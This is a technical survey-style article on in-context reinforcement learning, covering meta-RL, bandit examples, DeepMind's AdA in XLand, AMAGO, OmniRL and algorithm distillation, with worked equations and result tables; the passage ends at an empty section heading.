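# In-context reinforcement learning and self-improvement within a single episode

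## How a model can learn without changing its weights

In-context reinforcement learning is trial-and-error learning by a neural network whose weights, the numbers adjusted during training, no longer change. The result of each action enters the network's context, the material it reads before acting again, and over many steps its actions improve. What the network learns this way stays in the context and is lost when the context is cleared.

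The idea goes back to work on meta-learning, or learning to learn. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson et al., 2016) and *RL²* (Duan, Schulman et al., 2016) trained networks on many related tasks until the networks could master new ones without changing their weights. The name came later, from *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang et al., 2022), which trained a network to imitate the recorded progress of another learner.

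### The reinforcement learning problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent makes a series of decisions and receives numerical rewards for them. At each time step t, the agent's surroundings, called the environment, are in some state s, and the agent takes an action a. The environment returns a reward r and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. Often the agent receives only part of the state, called the observation o. For example, someone walking through a maze without a map sees only the corridor ahead.

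A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses. π(a | s) stands for the probability of taking action a in state s. A good policy earns a high return on average, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a run at the task:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes.

When the policy is a neural network, its weights θ fix all these probabilities. Ordinary training lets the network act for a while, works out which actions led to high returns, and shifts the weights so that those actions become more probable. Many methods do this by some version of the update

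θ_new = θ + α∇J(θ),

where J(θ) is the expected return with the present weights, ∇J(θ) is the direction in which a small change of weights raises it fastest, and α sets the size of the step. To choose an action, a network needs only a forward pass, a run of the data from input to output. An update usually needs a backward pass too, and Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, note how much memory and computation that can cost in a large network. It also takes a great deal of practice. Duan and colleagues pointed out that the networks of their day needed tens of thousands of episodes to master one Atari game, close to 40 days of play without rest. A human player managed with two hours.

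In this scheme, the agent learns only through changes to θ. If the updates stop, the policy assigns the same action probabilities to a given state no matter how many times the agent has visited it.

### A fixed rule with a growing input

That holds as long as the current state is the only thing the policy takes in. Suppose it also takes in the record of everything that has happened so far. The policy then has the form

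π(a | o, C), with C = (o₀, a₀, r₀, o₁, a₁, r₁, …),

where o is the current observation and C is the context. The weights behind π stay as they were, but C gets longer with every step. The function at step 500 is the function at step 5. Its input is different, so its output can be different too.

This may look like a trick of notation, but any ordinary learning algorithm has the same form. Take a program that keeps the average payoff of each option and picks the highest. It does not rewrite its own code as results come in. The code stays fixed while the data pile up, and the choices change because the data did. Laskin and colleagues make the point by definition: they call a policy that depends on a long history an "algorithm", where long means long enough to span the updates by which a learner improves. A network's weights could therefore hold a procedure for learning, while its context holds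 what the procedure has learned so far. (The networks of 2016 were recurrent: instead of rereading the record they carried a running summary of it in their internal activations, which did the job that the context does here.)

A given network won't necessarily work this way, because it may ignore the history or respond to it in ways that don't help. Training has to find weights that produce a useful response, and most tasks need a much more complex response than the one in the next example.

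### Six pulls of a two-armed bandit

In a bandit task, an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it does not know. The options are called "arms" because the task is named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and both otherwise give 0. The agent tosses a coin to choose its first arm, then repeats its last choice after a win and switches after a loss. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, analysed this rule for two coins of unknown bias.

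| Pull | Last entry in the record | Choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A (by coin toss) | 0 |
| 2 | A, 0 | B | 1 |
| 3 | B, 1 | B | 1 |
| 4 | B, 1 | B | 0 |
| 5 | B, 0 | A | 0 |
| 6 | A, 0 | B | 1 |

The rule never changes. It makes the first choice by coin toss. After that, it chooses B with probability 1 when the record ends in "A, 0" or "B, 1", and A with probability 1 when the record ends in "A, 1" or "B, 0". But anyone who saw only the choices would describe an agent that started with no preference and came to favour the better arm.

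Six pulls could be luck, of course, so the average over many runs is more telling. Write α and β for the two arms' chances of paying and pᵢ for the chance of a win on pull i. Robbins showed that

pᵢ₊₁ = (α + β − 1)pᵢ + (α + β − 2αβ).

If the arms win with probabilities 0.5 and 0.9, this becomes pᵢ₊₁ = 0.4pᵢ + 0.5. The first pull wins with probability 0.70, halfway between the two arms. The next five win with probabilities of about 0.78, 0.81, 0.82, 0.83 and 0.83. Moeini and colleagues use the term in-context improvement for this kind of rise in performance as information about the task accumulates in the context.

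The curve soon flattens, though, below the 0.90 that an agent would earn by always pulling B. Regret is the total shortfall against always pulling the best arm. Two of the six pulls in the table went to A, and each loses 0.4 on average, so the regret is 0.8. The rule uses only the latest result, so one unlucky pull of B sent the agent back to A on pull 5, even though B had by then given a reward on two of its three pulls and A had given none. However long the game goes on, an agent with this rule spends one pull in six on the worse arm.

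Robbins calculated that, for the least favourable pair of coins, the rule loses about 17 cents per one-dollar toss in the long run, compared with 50 cents for someone who picks a coin at random and sticks to it. He then described a rule whose long-run loss per toss shrinks to zero for any two coins. It tries each coin at preset times that become increasingly rare, and on all remaining tosses it uses the coin with the higher average so far. Like the first rule, this one never changes. It does better because it uses the whole record, and because the scheduled tries, a form of exploration, keep an early run of bad luck from ruling out the better coin for good.

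### Episodes and sessions

How much earlier experience a frozen policy can use depends on when its context is cleared. An episode is one attempt at a task, from start to reset, such as a single game played until it is won or lost. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reset returns the agent to the starting position but doesn't erase what it has learned, because that is stored in the weights. An agent with frozen weights keeps only the context that the surrounding software carries over. A session is the period over which the context carries forward, and it can span one episode or many.

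In Duan and colleagues' maze experiments, an agent went through the same maze, with the same hidden target, for several episodes and kept its memory from one episode to the next. Its memory was reset only at the end of this series, which they call a "trial", when it moved to a new maze. The best plan is to explore in the first episode and go straight to the target in the later ones. Without the carried-over memory, the agent would have to search again in every episode. To encourage early exploration, training maximised the total reward over the whole trial, so a detour that lowered the reward in the first episode could still be worthwhile if it raised the reward in the second.

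In their first bandit experiment, by contrast, Wang and colleagues made each episode 100 pulls at one bandit and then reset the memory. The session and the episode were therefore the same, so all the improvement had to happen within that one episode.

### Other ways of adapting after training

Large language models are better known for another kind of in-context learning, in which someone puts a few solved examples into the prompt. Given five film reviews marked as favourable or unfavourable, for instance, the model marks a sixth in the same way. Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, studied what happens when a model facing classification tasks gets rewards instead of annotated examples. Rewards are harder to learn from because each one concerns only the answer the model tried, and when there are many possible labels, a low score leaves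 most of them possible. The model's own choices also determine what evidence it gets. Laskin and colleagues likewise distinguish between learning from a prompt that someone provides and learning from one's own behaviour through trial and error.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on new data. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, compare weight updates with adaptation in context. An agent that adapts by gradient steps computes new weights θ′ from its experience and then acts by π_θ′(a | o), while an agent that adapts in context keeps θ and acts by π_θ(a | o, C), where C is the context. Deleting C returns the second agent to its starting point, but the first keeps what it learned until someone restores the old weights.

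Test-time training is a borderline case, because it changes weights while the model is in use. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has the model process text in chunks and, after each chunk, uses a single gradient step to adjust one of the weight matrices inside the network's standard processing blocks. These "fast weights" store information from the text already processed, while the network's other weights stay frozen. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) goes further and runs full reinforcement learning on one hard problem, so that the model trains on its earlier attempts before making new ones.

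An observer who saw only the attempts and their scores could not tell test-time training from in-context reinforcement learning, because in both the model tries, gets a score and does better. Test-time training stores the improvement in the weights, whereas in-context reinforcement learning stores it in the context. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey that found 87 papers on test-time training, takes the method's growth as a sign that the old division between training and use is giving way to a range of timescales for updates. That is a fair description of the research field, though any particular system still either changes its weights or doesn't.

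Some systems learn in context even though they keep their memory outside the network. *Sensi* (2026) describes a game-playing agent that writes its findings to a database, and on every turn the software puts material from the database back into the context. The agent can build on its findings over hundreds of turns, far more than would fit in the context at once. This is still in-context learning because the weights don't change and the database affects the agent's actions only through what the network reads.

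### Three checks

Moeini and colleagues define in-context reinforcement learning as a forward pass that carries out some reinforcement learning algorithm on the context. They present this as a hypothesis about why such agents adapt, and it is hard to confirm from behaviour. Run and Ding prefer a definition that an experimenter can test, in which a model with fixed parameters uses its history of interaction to infer the hidden structure of a task and choose better actions later. Under either definition, someone who claims to have observed in-context reinforcement learning should be able to show that the weights were frozen, performance rose with experience, and the rise depended on the feedback.

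Whoever runs the model can check directly that its weights stayed fixed, but showing that its performance improved takes more care. The evidence has to be a curve of performance against experience, because a high final score may only reflect training on something similar, which can help a model do well on its first attempt at a new task. A curve of the best result so far can also mislead, because the best result tends to rise with repeated attempts even if the model learns nothing, just as the highest roll of a die does. A fair comparison gives the same model the same number of attempts with an empty context each time.

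Testing whether the rise depends on the feedback requires changing the feedback. Run and Ding call for a counterfactual test that pairs the same observation with different contexts and checks whether the policy shifts in the direction each context supports and earns more as a result. The win-stay rule shows what to expect from a system that uses its rewards. With true rewards, it settles at 0.83 wins per pull. If fair coin flips replace the rewards in its record, it drifts between the arms and stays at 0.70, where it began. If every reward in the record is reversed, it comes to prefer the worse arm and drops to about 0.64.

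Researchers most often leave out the check on whether a model's improvement depends on feedback. Run and Ding observe that many evaluations measure performance on unseen tasks or average gains from longer prompts, neither of which isolates the effect of rewards. Some studies have run this check. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input from their network in 2016, its performance fell to chance on every bandit task. With language models, *Reward Is Enough* (2025) reports that performance dropped when all the rewards were set to zero. But in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) found that small and mid-sized language models that read the raw record of their earlier attempts improved almost as much when the rewards in the record were reversed, random or missing.

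## Networks trained by reinforcement to learn new tasks from memory

A network uses the rewards in its record only if training has rewarded it for doing so. The oldest method is to train the network by reinforcement on many tasks that require different behaviour. No fixed behaviour does well on all of them, so the network scores well only if it identifies the task it is facing and acts accordingly.

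### The outer and the inner loop

This training runs one learning process inside another. In the inner loop, the network spends a session of several episodes on a single task with frozen weights, so any improvement must come from its memory. In the outer loop, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm collects many such sessions, each starting with a newly drawn task and an empty memory, and adjusts the weights.

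The outer loop raises the expected return, as ordinary training does, but it sums rewards across episode resets until the end of the session. At each step, Duan and colleagues' network received the current state, its previous action, the reward for that action and a flag marking the end of an episode, but no label identifying the task.

### Why the total pays for exploration

In a hypothetical task, an agent is in a room with four closed doors, and a goal worth 10 points is behind one of them. Opening a door subtracts 3 points from the agent's score. A prize worth 3 points is in plain view, and taking either the prize or the goal ends the episode. The agent gets two episodes in the same room, and the goal stays behind the same door.

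An agent that tries the doors one after another opens 2.5 of them on average, so it earns an average of 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 points in its first episode. In the second episode it goes straight to the right door and earns 10 − 3 = 7. An agent that acts at random picks each of the five options with equal chance at every step, including doors it has already tried, and averages half a point per episode.

| Strategy | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Total |
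|---|---|---|---|
| Search, then return to the goal | 2.5 | 7 | 9.5 |
| Take the visible prize twice | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Act at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If only the first episode counted, the agent should take the prize. Over two episodes, it should search, because it loses half a point by searching but gains four extra points later.

An untrained network behaves much like the random agent. Occasionally, by chance, it finds the goal and then opens the same door in the second episode, and those sessions score well. The outer loop makes the actions in those sessions more probable, including the search that lost points at the time, so nobody has to program a bonus for exploring. But if the software wiped the memory after each episode, the best possible total would be 6, and training would teach the network not to open the doors.

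Ideally, the outer loop produces a Bayes-optimal policy, which earns the highest average total reward possible for an agent that starts out knowing only how the tasks are distributed. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), to get close to this ideal, the network must be expressive enough to represent such a policy, and training must find the best weights. The early experiments suggest that the difficulty was mainly in training.

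### The networks of 2016

Duan and colleagues used a recurrent network with 256 units. Their bandits had between 5 and 50 arms, each paying 1 with a probability drawn at random between 0 and 1. They compared the network with several standard algorithms. The Gittins index scores each arm by its payoff so far plus the value of learning more about it, and is optimal when the game has no end and later rewards count for less. UCB1 adds a bonus to arms it has seldom tried. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payoff for each arm from the evidence and picks the highest. The table gives average total rewards over 1,000 new bandits.

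| Game | Trained network | Gittins index | UCB1 | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pulls, 50 arms | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| 100 pulls, 10 arms | 83.5 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 76.7 |
| 500 pulls, 50 arms | 438.9 | 463.7 | 457.6 | 427.2 |

The network did well in short games, which the standard algorithms were mostly not designed for, but fell behind in the longest game with the most arms. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the choices of the Gittins index, and it matched the index's performance. Evidently, a network of that size could represent the better strategy, but reinforcement learning in the outer loop had not found it.

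The same pattern appeared in small random worlds with ten states and five actions, where each episode lasted ten steps. After 10 episodes the network had earned 156.2 points on average, against 150.2 for the best standard algorithm. After 100 episodes it was behind, with 1,913.7 points against 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues attribute the early lead to the network's readiness to exploit what it had already learned. Each world has 140 unknown quantities, far too many to estimate in the first 10 episodes' hundred steps, and the network settled sooner on actions that seemed to work.

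In the maze task, the network saw only images from inside the maze. It trained on 1,000 layouts, with two episodes in each, and Duan and colleagues tested it on another 1,000. In the best training run, the average successful path shortened from 52.4 steps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second. When the agent had three more episodes than in training, the path grew slightly longer, to between 42 and 44 steps. Sometimes the agent did not retain the target's location and searched for it again. In larger mazes than any it had trained on, the path still shortened, from 180.1 steps in the first episode to 151.8 in the second.

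Wang and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, were more interested in tasks with a hidden regularity that a learner could exploit. One of their bandits had eleven arms and lasted five pulls. Nine arms gave a reward of 1, a target arm gave 5, and the last arm gave between 0.1 and 1. The last arm was the worst choice for immediate reward, but the exact amount it gave revealed which arm was the target. Trying the ordinary arms in turn until the target is found yields an average total of 11 over the five pulls. Pulling the informative arm once and then the target four times yields 20.55. The trained network used this second strategy, while Thompson sampling and UCB searched for the target because they had no way to use the clue.

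In another of their bandit tasks, the payoff probabilities drifted quickly in some sessions and slowly in others. The network gave more weight to recent results when the changes were fast, and it had lower regret than the standard methods. Few later studies have tested similar changes, and Run and Ding object that a good score on new tasks does not show that an agent would recover if its task changed midway.

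Wang and colleagues also borrowed an experiment from the psychologist Harry Harlow, who in the 1940s gave monkeys pairs of unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. Practised monkeys chose at random the first time they saw a new pair and chose correctly after that. The network learned to do the same with pairs of photographs it had never seen. Even with the better of two network designs, only 43% of training runs reached that level, though the runs differed only in their random starting point.

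### AdA and the worlds of XLand

For several years, most work of this kind used either very simple tasks or small sets of hard ones because, as *XLand-100B* (2024) explains, training on many different tasks took so much time and money. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) was the first large attempt to overcome that limit. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained it in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

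A task in XLand combines a landscape, some movable objects, a goal and sometimes other players. The agent sees the world in the first person, as pixels, and earns reward only while the goal condition holds. Each task also has "production rules", which work like a toy chemistry. A rule might make a yellow sphere and a black cube vanish when they come close together and put a purple cube in their place. The software can hide a rule in whole or in part, so that the agent has to discover by experiment which objects combine, and a wrong combination can use up an object it needs. An episode lasts 10 to 40 seconds. In training, AdA had between one and six episodes at each task before the software wiped its memory. (Bauer and colleagues call the single run a "trial" and the series an "episode", which reverses the usage of Duan and colleagues.)

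Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. One remedy compared AdA's scores on each candidate task with those of a dummy player that did nothing, and kept the task only if the scores met certain conditions. A more elaborate method, prioritised level replay, kept an archive of tasks on which the agent still seemed to have much to gain, judging by its last episode, when it had already had a chance to adapt. Both methods clearly beat drawing tasks at random. Prioritised level replay did best when the agent had many episodes. The tasks it selected became more complex as training went on, although complexity was not a target.

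AdA's memory was a Transformer, a network that keeps a record of earlier steps and uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the entries relevant to the current decision. A plain recurrent network of the same size, which must compress everything into a running summary, failed to adapt in XLand. Adding attention to the recurrent network brought its performance most of the way up to the Transformer's.

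Bauer and colleagues trained their main single-player agent, AdA, for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks, then tested it on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. Its score improved with further episodes on more than 80% of the new tasks. They scored only the last episode of each series, so the improvement could not come from picking the best of several attempts. It also did not come from a weak start, since AdA did as well in its first episode as an agent trained only for single episodes.

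The team wrote 30 tasks by hand and gave them to AdA and to human players who had practised in XLand. Median scores rose with the number of episodes for both, and AdA's rose at least as steeply, especially at first. The human players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the result is better evidence of how fast each side improved than of which was better. People, but not AdA, could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, which hardly ever comes up in XLand. AdA solved other tasks that people failed, probably because those tasks required very precise control.

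AdA's speed on new tasks also came after far more practice than the human players had. Its 100 billion training steps amount to more than a century of play at XLand's normal speed, while the human players had only a short time to get used to the controls.

A separate agent, trained partly on cooperative tasks, adapted on almost 90% of new two-player tasks. When paired with a copy of itself, it began to divide the work during the session, although training had rewarded only reaching the shared goal.

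Bauer and colleagues then varied one factor at a time. Larger networks scored higher, especially when the agent had many episodes, so size improved adaptation more than the first attempt. But when both trained from scratch, a Transformer with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million. The larger one did better only when it spent its first 4 billion steps partly imitating a smaller, already trained agent. A longer memory and a larger pool of tasks also helped. Agents trained on 25 billion tasks beat those trained on 200 million, and the larger network gained more from the additional tasks.

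The number of episodes in training also limited how long agents kept improving. Agents trained on up to six episodes improved until about the thirteenth. When Bauer and colleagues raised the training maximum to 24 episodes and quadrupled how far back the memory reached, agents kept adapting for more than half an hour of play. Extending the memory without adding training episodes had no effect, because training had never required the agent to use the extra memory.

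### Keeping long memories stable

Long sessions are hard to train on partly because of the discount factor, γ. Grigsby, Fan and Zhu (2023), in *AMAGO*, note that nearly all earlier methods used a γ of at most 0.99 to keep training stable. At that value, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its full amount, so the outer loop barely reinforces a search whose reward comes that late. At 0.999, it counts for about 61%. AMAGO trains with many values of γ at once so that at least some give a useful signal at any stage, and it normally chooses actions using a γ of 0.999 or higher.

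AMAGO also changes the network in two ways. The usual method trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate how much reward will follow, each with its own memory. AMAGO runs both from a single Transformer, which saves much computation but had proved unstable in earlier work. Grigsby and colleagues also found that a Transformer's attention in reinforcement learning tends to narrow onto a few remembered steps until training breaks down, and they altered the architecture to prevent this. On a suite of 39 memory tasks, a version with the shared Transformer but without the other changes collapsed on nine, while the full version collapsed on none. In another test, the full version learned to recall at step 10,000 something it had seen only at step 1.

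Training directly on reward also lets the outer loop find a fast learner. On a task where the agent must find a key and then a door, AMAGO converged several thousand steps sooner than algorithm distillation, whose learning speed depends on the learning records it imitates.

### Randomly generated worlds

XLand was never released, and its 10⁴⁰ tasks all share one kind of physics. Recent work returns to the small random worlds of 2016 and generates far more of them. *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) presents AnyMDP, a generator that randomises both where each action leads and what reward it gives. Its worlds have up to 128 states and five actions. The generator also makes random moves exponentially unlikely to reach the most valuable states, so an agent has to explore step by step.

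The researchers trained a network called OmniRL on 6 billion steps in such worlds. Its outer loop uses imitation, which takes much less compute than reinforcement. Because the researchers made the worlds, a program can calculate the best action in every state. During training, the network receives a record produced by several good and bad players and learns to predict the best action at each step. After training, it acts without being given the best actions, and the record consists of its own actions and rewards.

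On new worlds with 64 states, OmniRL scored 91.3% within 25 episodes, on a scale where random play is 0% and perfect play is 100%. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the value of every action in every state, reached 83.7% after about 5,100 episodes. OmniRL also did well on several common test problems it had not been trained on, though not on all that were tried. On a frozen lake problem, where moves often go in an unintended direction, it reached 79.5% after 245 episodes, while Q-learning reached 96% after about 10,000. OmniRL needed suitably scaled rewards, and the researchers had to divide continuous problems into discrete states before using it on them.

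In *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing*, Zighem and Vie (2026) take the same idea further and argue that the design of training tasks should be a main subject of research. They complain that no work on in-context reinforcement learning treats it as one, which seems unfair to AnyMDP. Their own small network reads a table instead of the whole history. For every state and action, the table lists how often the agent has tried that action, the average reward and which states it led to. When the state is fully visible, the table contains all the information the history holds about the task, and it stays the same size however long the agent plays. After training only on synthetic worlds, the network solved a five-by-five grid in a median of 6 episodes, compared with 53 for a strong standard algorithm and 1,205 for Q-learning. The method works only for small worlds,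 because the table grows with the square of the number of states, and it breaks down when the agent sees only part of the state.

Language models have also been trained this way. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains a language model over repeated episodes of games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack and tests it on other games, including Mastermind.

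### Learning a task or recognising it

The most serious objection to these results is that the inner loop may involve very little learning. Moeini and colleagues describe the suspicion that an early network simply identifies which of its training tasks the present one most resembles and then behaves as it would there. This is enough in the room with four doors, where only four tasks exist, but such a network would fail on a task unlike any in training.

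Wang and colleagues trained networks on bandits in which one arm's payoff probability was always 1 minus the other's. The networks did worse on bandits with unrelated arms because they still relied on this relationship. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that what a network learns from a narrow range of tasks is little help with new kinds of behaviour. It cites a study of Atari games in which meta-reinforcement learning did no better than plain pre-training on many tasks.

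Wang, Shao and colleagues tested the objection by changing the number of training tasks while keeping the amount of data the same. They measured how much the network's error in predicting the best action fell as its record grew, where 0% meant that the record didn't help.

| Training tasks | Largest fall in error, training tasks | Largest fall in error, new tasks | Steps to reach 80%, training tasks |
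|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 81.0% | 17.9% | 880 |
| 1,000 | over 65.4% | 38.0% | not reached |
| 10,000 | at least 86.6% | 84.4% | 2,400 |
| 128,000 | at least 84.5% | at least 84.8% | 5,200 |

The objection holds for the network trained on 100 tasks, which adapts quickly to worlds it was trained on and hardly at all to others. Further training kept improving its performance on the old worlds but made it worse on new ones. The network trained on 128,000 tasks does as well on new worlds as on old ones, but it adapts about six times more slowly, even on worlds from the training set. This suggests that it is not just recognising worlds it has memorised. An agent that has memorised a hundred worlds needs only enough evidence to tell them apart, while one that hasn't must find out where each of 80 combinations of state and action leads. Wang, Shao and colleagues conclude that short tests can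 mislead, since a network that only recognises tasks may beat a real learner over the first few episodes.

So the objection holds for networks trained on few tasks but is much weaker for those trained on many. The variety of training tasks matters as well as their number. A version of OmniRL trained on worlds from an older, simpler generator did well on similar worlds but scored zero on a pendulum problem where the version trained on AnyMDP scored between 73% and 92%. AdA's failure with the tool task also suggests that variety matters. AdA could discover new rules and new combinations of objects, but not a kind of action that its training had almost never required.

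The distinction between recognizing a task and learning one is also less sharp than it sounds. Even a Bayes-optimal agent only infers which of the possible tasks it faces. With four possible tasks, that amounts to looking up an answer, but with infinitely many possible worlds it amounts to estimating how a world works, which is what people ordinarily mean by learning. It is hard to tell from a network's scores where it falls between the two. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) reports that a trained navigation agent often went straight to a reward it had encountered once, and that it outperformed Q-learning on the same data. Either prior knowledge of how such mazes are laid out or a better learning procedure would produce this result, so some researchers have turned to studying the computation inside the network.

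## Algorithm distillation: imitating the record of another learner's progress

In long bandit games, Duan and colleagues' network did better when it learned to copy the Gittins index than when it trained on reward. Algorithm distillation extends this kind of copying to reinforcement learning in general. Laskin and colleagues let an ordinary learning algorithm practise on many tasks, saved the full record of its progress on each, and trained a transformer to predict the algorithm's next action at each step. The transformer then improved at new tasks while its weights stayed frozen.

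### From a learner's record to a network that learns

The algorithm that produces the records is called the source algorithm. It starts each training task with fresh weights, plays badly at first, and learns to play well by updating them. The software saves every observation, action and reward in order, but not the weights. Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 of these learning histories for their grid worlds and 4,000 for a three-dimensional maze.

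The transformer trains on stretches of these histories, drawn at random and long enough to cover several episodes. Training minimises the loss

L(θ) = − Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ(aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ | hₜ₋₁⁽ⁿ⁾, oₜ⁽ⁿ⁾),

where n numbers the tasks and t the steps, a is the action the source algorithm took, o is the observation it had just received, and h is the history up to that point. P_θ is the probability that the transformer, with weights θ, gives to that action. A confident and correct prediction adds almost nothing to the loss, while an action to which the transformer gave a low probability adds a lot. Rewards enter only as part of h. Nothing in the loss asks for high rewards, and the transformer doesn't act in any environment during training.

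After training, the transformer starts a new task with frozen weights, an empty context and no examples of good play. It samples an action from its predictions, the environment responds, and the software adds the observation, action and reward to the context. Once the context is full, the oldest steps drop out.

Training a network to predict another learner's actions can make the network a learner too, as a hypothetical example shows. A machine has a red button and a green button, and only one of them gives a reward. The rewarded button is red in half of the tasks and green in the other half. The source algorithm presses the rewarded button 50% of the time in its first episode, 70% in its second and 90% in its third. A network that ignores the history can do no better than give each button a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 per action. A network that works out from the rewards which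 button is the right one can predict the 50%, 70% and 90%, which lowers its average loss to 0.54. At the start of the second episode, this network has to read a record in which the rewarded button was pressed 50% of the time and give that button a probability of 70%. This is why Laskin and colleagues argue that accurate prediction requires the network to infer both the current policy and the improved policy that comes next.

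When the trained network is used, its context contains its own record of play instead of the source algorithm's. After an episode of random presses, the most likely continuation is that of a learner that has begun to press the rewarded button more often, so the network does the same. That episode is then added to the context, which makes even better play the most likely continuation.

Records of expert play would not have this effect. An expert presses the rewarded button every time, so the network can predict every action but the first with the rule "repeat the last press", without using the rewards. A network that had learned this rule would pick a button at random and keep pressing it, whether or not it gave a reward.

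### The experiments of 2022

Laskin and colleagues chose tasks that an agent cannot identify just by looking. They compared algorithm distillation with the source algorithm, with RL² (Duan and colleagues' method of training on reward), and with expert distillation. Expert distillation uses the same transformer and long context but trains only on the play of fully trained experts.

One experiment used a bandit with 10 arms and 100 pulls, with learning histories generated by UCB. The rewards favoured the odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training and the even-numbered arms 95% of the time in testing, so a network that had only learned to prefer odd arms would do badly. Algorithm distillation nearly matched UCB's score on these reversed bandits, while RL² did well only on bandits like those in training. Expert distillation did better than guessing on familiar bandits but poorly overall. Because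 the reversed pattern did appear in training, though rarely, the result shows that the network could overcome a misleading preference, but not that it could learn something entirely new.

The other tasks involved searching for hidden places. In Dark Room, the agent starts at the centre of a 9-by-9 grid and has 20 steps per episode. It observes its own coordinates but not the goal's, and it earns a reward of 1 for every step at the goal. A harder version has a 17-by-17 grid and gives the reward only once. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent has 50 steps to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, with a reward of 1 for each. The key and the door can each be on any of 81 squares, which makes 6,561 possible tasks. The training histories covered fewer than 2,000 of them.

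Watermaze is a three-dimensional world that the agent sees in the first person, as images of 72 by 96 pixels. The agent has 50 steps to find a hidden platform, and coloured patterns on the walls can help it remember where the platform is. The platform can be anywhere, so the number of possible tasks is infinite.

Algorithm distillation improved from episode to episode in all of these environments. It matched RL²'s final performance on the grid worlds and came within 13% of it on Watermaze, although RL² had trained for a billion steps. The agent can learn the goal's location only from the reward, so the scores could hardly have risen if the network had not used its rewards.

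Expert distillation stayed flat or got worse in both versions of Dark Room and in Watermaze. Experts go straight to the goal, so their records contain no examples of searching that the network could imitate when it doesn't know where the goal is. Expert distillation improved slightly in Dark Key-to-Door, where each episode starts on a random square and the agent sometimes starts near the key.

In another test, the models started with part of a source algorithm's history in context. The play in these excerpts ranged from nearly random to nearly expert. Expert distillation roughly maintained the level of play it was given. Algorithm distillation improved from every starting level until its play was nearly optimal, and it got there sooner when the starting level was higher.

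### How much history the network needs

The context has to be long enough to show improvement. When Laskin and colleagues varied its length, they saw the first signs of learning with a context of about one episode, but the network needed a context of two to four episodes to become nearly optimal. A one-episode context still holds most of the previous attempt when a new one starts, including any reward the agent found, while a much shorter context loses that information before the agent can use it.

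The number of training tasks also mattered. In Dark Key-to-Door, networks trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks did not improve on new ones. Those trained on 37, 75 or 151 improved a little over 300 episodes, and those trained on 1,212 or 2,424 did best. This fits the later finding with OmniRL that networks trained on few tasks only recognise them. In-context learning did not require a large network. The standard transformer had only four layers, and networks of every size the researchers tried learned in context, although deeper and wider ones did better. A recurrent network also learned in context, but less well.

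### How a copy can learn faster than its source

On the grid worlds, the source algorithm ran 100 copies of its agent at once, all sharing one set of weights, and the software saved a separate history for each copy. Play improves quickly in each history because the shared weights were trained on the experience of all 100 copies. A transformer that imitates such a history learns at that pace from the experience of a single agent.

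Laskin and colleagues obtained a similar gain with only one agent. They ran the source algorithm on 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes each and kept every tenth episode, which left histories of 200 episodes. The transformer trained on these shortened histories learned much faster than the source algorithm. In the example with the two buttons, deleting the second episode from every record would leave records in which the learner jumps from 50% to 90%. A learner can make that jump because a single reward is enough to show which button gives the reward. The source algorithm had enough evidence to do the same, but it took longer because it changes its weights in small steps.

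Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive what a perfect copy would do. Its policy is

π*(a | h) = Σ_M P(M | h) P(a | h, M),

where M ranges over the possible tasks and h now includes the current observation. P(M | h) is the probability of each task given the history so far, and P(a | h, M) is the probability that the source algorithm would take action a at that point on that task. Drawing an action from this mixture is equivalent to drawing a task in proportion to its probability and then acting as the source algorithm would on it, which is close to the idea behind Thompson sampling.

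If the source algorithm chose its actions from h alone, P(a | h, M) would be the same for every task, and a perfect copy would be the source algorithm itself. But when the histories omit the other 99 agents or nine out of ten episodes, the source algorithm's actions depend on experience that the copy can't see. The copy has to infer the task from what remains, using what it learned in training about the range of tasks, so its speed depends on the new task resembling the training tasks. The source algorithm's speed doesn't depend on this resemblance, and its final scores were slightly higher, but it had to train a separate network for each task.

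### Making histories without a learner

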